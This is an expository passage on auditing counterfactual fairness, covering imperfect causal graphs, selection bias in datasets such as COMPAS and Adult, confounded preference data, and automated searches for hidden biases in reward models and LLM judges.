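If nobody can name the models, an algorithm can look for graphs that fit the data. It usually finds several, which agree on some arrows and differ on others. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, Su, Tan and colleagues sort the other variables into those that the protected attribute definitely affects, those it definitely doesn't, and those it may affect. If the known facts about a person include none that the attribute affects or may affect, the counterfactual has a single answer. Otherwise, they calculate bounds by going through the possible sets of affected variables,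 which is much quicker than going through every graph. A complaint about an essay nearly always needs bounds, because the known facts include the essay, which the attribute may have affected.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, also start from a family of graphs, remove those that contradict existing knowledge of the subject, and sample possible values of the effect from each remaining graph. In data from COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, they found that scores were higher for African-American defendants because of common causes, such as birthplace, and lower for older defendants because of a direct effect of age. The first result is an association and does not show that the tool reacts to race.

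Rho and colleagues pool the values from all the graphs before taking an interval, which can hide a result that only a few graphs imply. If 50 graphs remain and one of them implies severe discrimination, that graph contributes 2% of the values. A 95% interval could exclude all of them, because it cuts 2.5% from each end. Russell and colleagues similarly reject averaging over models because the average may hide a large violation under one of them. It seems wiser for an auditor to publish the results for each graph.

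### People who are missing from the data

All these methods use data only about people who got far enough to be recorded. Studies of counterfactual fairness usually assume that if the women in a dataset had been men, they would on average have looked like the men in it. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* points out that random assignment guarantees this in a medical trial, but that it is hard to believe of law-school applicants. In the 1950s, most men who went to college would probably not have gone if they had been born women, so they would have had no college grades to compare.

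The assumption can also be unfair to the people it should help. Suppose a disability halves the time a person can study, and someone with it still does well enough to apply to law school. Without the disability, this person would probably have been an outstanding applicant, but a model built on the usual assumption predicts that they would have been an average one.

Sometimes the data refute the assumption. Suppose women make up half of the population but a third of a dataset, so that men are twice as likely to be in it. The assumption then implies that each woman's chance of being in the dataset would have doubled if she had been a man, which is impossible for any woman whose chance was above 50%. In Adult, a widely used set of US census records, the corresponding limit is about 48%, but everyone in the census who met a few conditions on age, hours and income was certain to be included.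 Therefore, no model with independent background terms and no causes of sex can give the right counterfactuals for these records. Wu and colleagues tested their bounds on the same records and reached a clear verdict of unfairness for four of eight kinds of people. They compared their method with one that assumes there are no hidden common causes, and if their own figures also depend on that assumption, those verdicts are less reliable than they appear.

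A dataset that passes this check may still violate the assumption. If the assumption is violated, a predictor that is fair according to the model is only guaranteed to have equal average results across groups in that dataset.

### What an auditor can say about a grader

An auditor can avoid some of this uncertainty because a grader will score any text. If the auditor assigns one of two names to each prompt at random and scores each prompt once, the results give the average effect of the name, but the share of verdicts that change with the name could still be anywhere from 10% to 90%, as in the experiment above. Scoring each prompt under both names gives the exact share and shows which prompts are affected.

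For human writing, the same approach measures the effect of an edit. The effect of a different upbringing remains a guess, but sometimes every reasonable guess leads to the same verdict. Jamal's essay scored 66 and needed 68 to pass. Without the dialect and under the name Greg, its score would equal the quality of its content. If teachers agree that with a different upbringing the content of his essay would have been worth between 68 and 73 points, he would have passed anywhere in that range. If they think it might have been worth only 65, it is uncertain whether he would have passed.

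Preference data are harder, because the prompt writers, topics and annotators may all be linked. Suppose that some annotators choose the more formal of two answers 80% of the time and others do so 50% of the time, whether or not the prompt is in dialect. The first group labels 70% of the dialect prompts but only 30% of the rest, perhaps because of the topics they cover. The formal answer then wins 71% of the time for dialect prompts and 59% of the time for other prompts. A reward model could learn to favor formal answers more strongly for people who write in dialect, even though no annotator reacted to dialect.

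A paired test would still find the bias in the finished reward model, but the auditor couldn't conclude that prejudiced annotators caused it. If the developer recorded who labelled each prompt, comparing prompts labelled by the same annotator would help identify the cause. Assigning annotators to prompts at random would be better.

| Case | What the auditor can estimate | What would claim too much |
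|---|---|---|
| The auditor sets the attribute in a prompt, such as a name | The direct effect on each prompt and the average effect | That the user's race or gender has this effect |
| A language model wrote the text, with stored sampling noise | The average effect over repeated runs, and an individual verdict under one noise model | That this is the text the model would have written, whatever the noise model |
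| A person wrote the text | The direct effect of an edit, and a range for the effect of a different background | A single counterfactual grade for that person |
| Topics and annotators are linked in preference data | A difference between groups, with a sensitivity analysis or bounds for its cause | That annotators' prejudice caused the difference |
| Nobody has named the spurious attribute | Nothing about that attribute until somebody proposes it | That the grader is free of bias because known biases are absent |

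### Spurious attributes that nobody has named

Most work on debiasing starts from a list of attributes to correct for. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects reward models for five attributes, including length, exclamation marks and bold text, and acknowledges that it is unclear whether the method works for others. Reward models probably do have other biases, since *One Bias After Another* found that five strong reward models were also biased by the order of answers and by styles typical of particular language models.

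Several teams now use language models to look for candidate biases. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) starts with seven known biases of language-model judges. A larger model rewrites the wrong answer in each pair to exploit one of them. When the judge picks the wrong answer, it has to explain its choice and then elaborate on the explanation. The larger model reads the result and names a possible new bias. To test this candidate, the larger model rewrites the wrong answers in a separate benchmark to exploit it. If the judge makes more errors than it did before the rewrite, the candidate is added to the list and the search repeats.

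This produced 14 to 48 biases for each of seven judges, such as a preference for novel information. Rewriting the wrong answers to exploit these biases raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average.

Any increase in errors, however small, is enough to count as evidence of a new bias, so a rewrite with no systematic effect would qualify almost half the time. Lai and colleagues also report the average increase on the benchmark they used to select the biases, which makes it look larger than it would on fresh data. A rewrite that merely confused a judge would also push its error rate towards 50%, the rate for guessing. Confusion cannot fully explain the increase, because four of the seven judges ended up slightly above 50%. Lai and colleagues report further checks indicating that longer or altered answers do not explain the effect. A rewrite of the same size that exploits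 no bias would be a useful control.

*RewardExplainer* uses a stricter test. A language model reads two answers to the same prompt and proposes a feature to explain why the reward model preferred one. Another model adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Explanations from models trained on the results of such tests passed 38 to 48% of the time, compared with 35 to 38% for GPT-4o without that training and 19 to 23% for an older method that uses a fixed list of attributes. If any change in the right direction counts, edits that moved scores at random would pass about 25% of the time. More than half of the trained models' explanations still failed, so an auditor should test each one before accepting it.

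From 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, the method identified six suspected biases, including padding, polished wording and precise statements of uncertainty. People have to review the list because some of these features can be merits. For example, stating a confidence level improves an answer if the level is accurate and is a fault if it is made up.

The researchers then trained the reward model on pairs in which the worse answer had one of the six features. Its accuracy on a benchmark of such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from additional training. The targeted data mattered more on a second benchmark, which covers judging biases. It raised accuracy there from 69.0% to 74.5%, while ordinary data raised it to 70.1%.

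Language models can also draft part of the causal graph. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, have a language model list the qualities that ought to determine an answer's score. They tested the resulting reward model's accuracy on a benchmark, which does not show whether the list was right. If an auditor asked a language model for a full graph of how a writer's background affects an essay, the result would be a set of hypotheses. The auditor could test some of them, for example by checking whether two features are unrelated among essays on the same topic, but several different graphs would usually pass the same tests.

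A search can only find attributes that appear in its samples and that a language model can describe. If a spurious attribute affects 1% of answer pairs, a sample of 50 pairs will contain no example of it about 60% of the time. Features of a dialect that few writers in the data use could easily be that rare.
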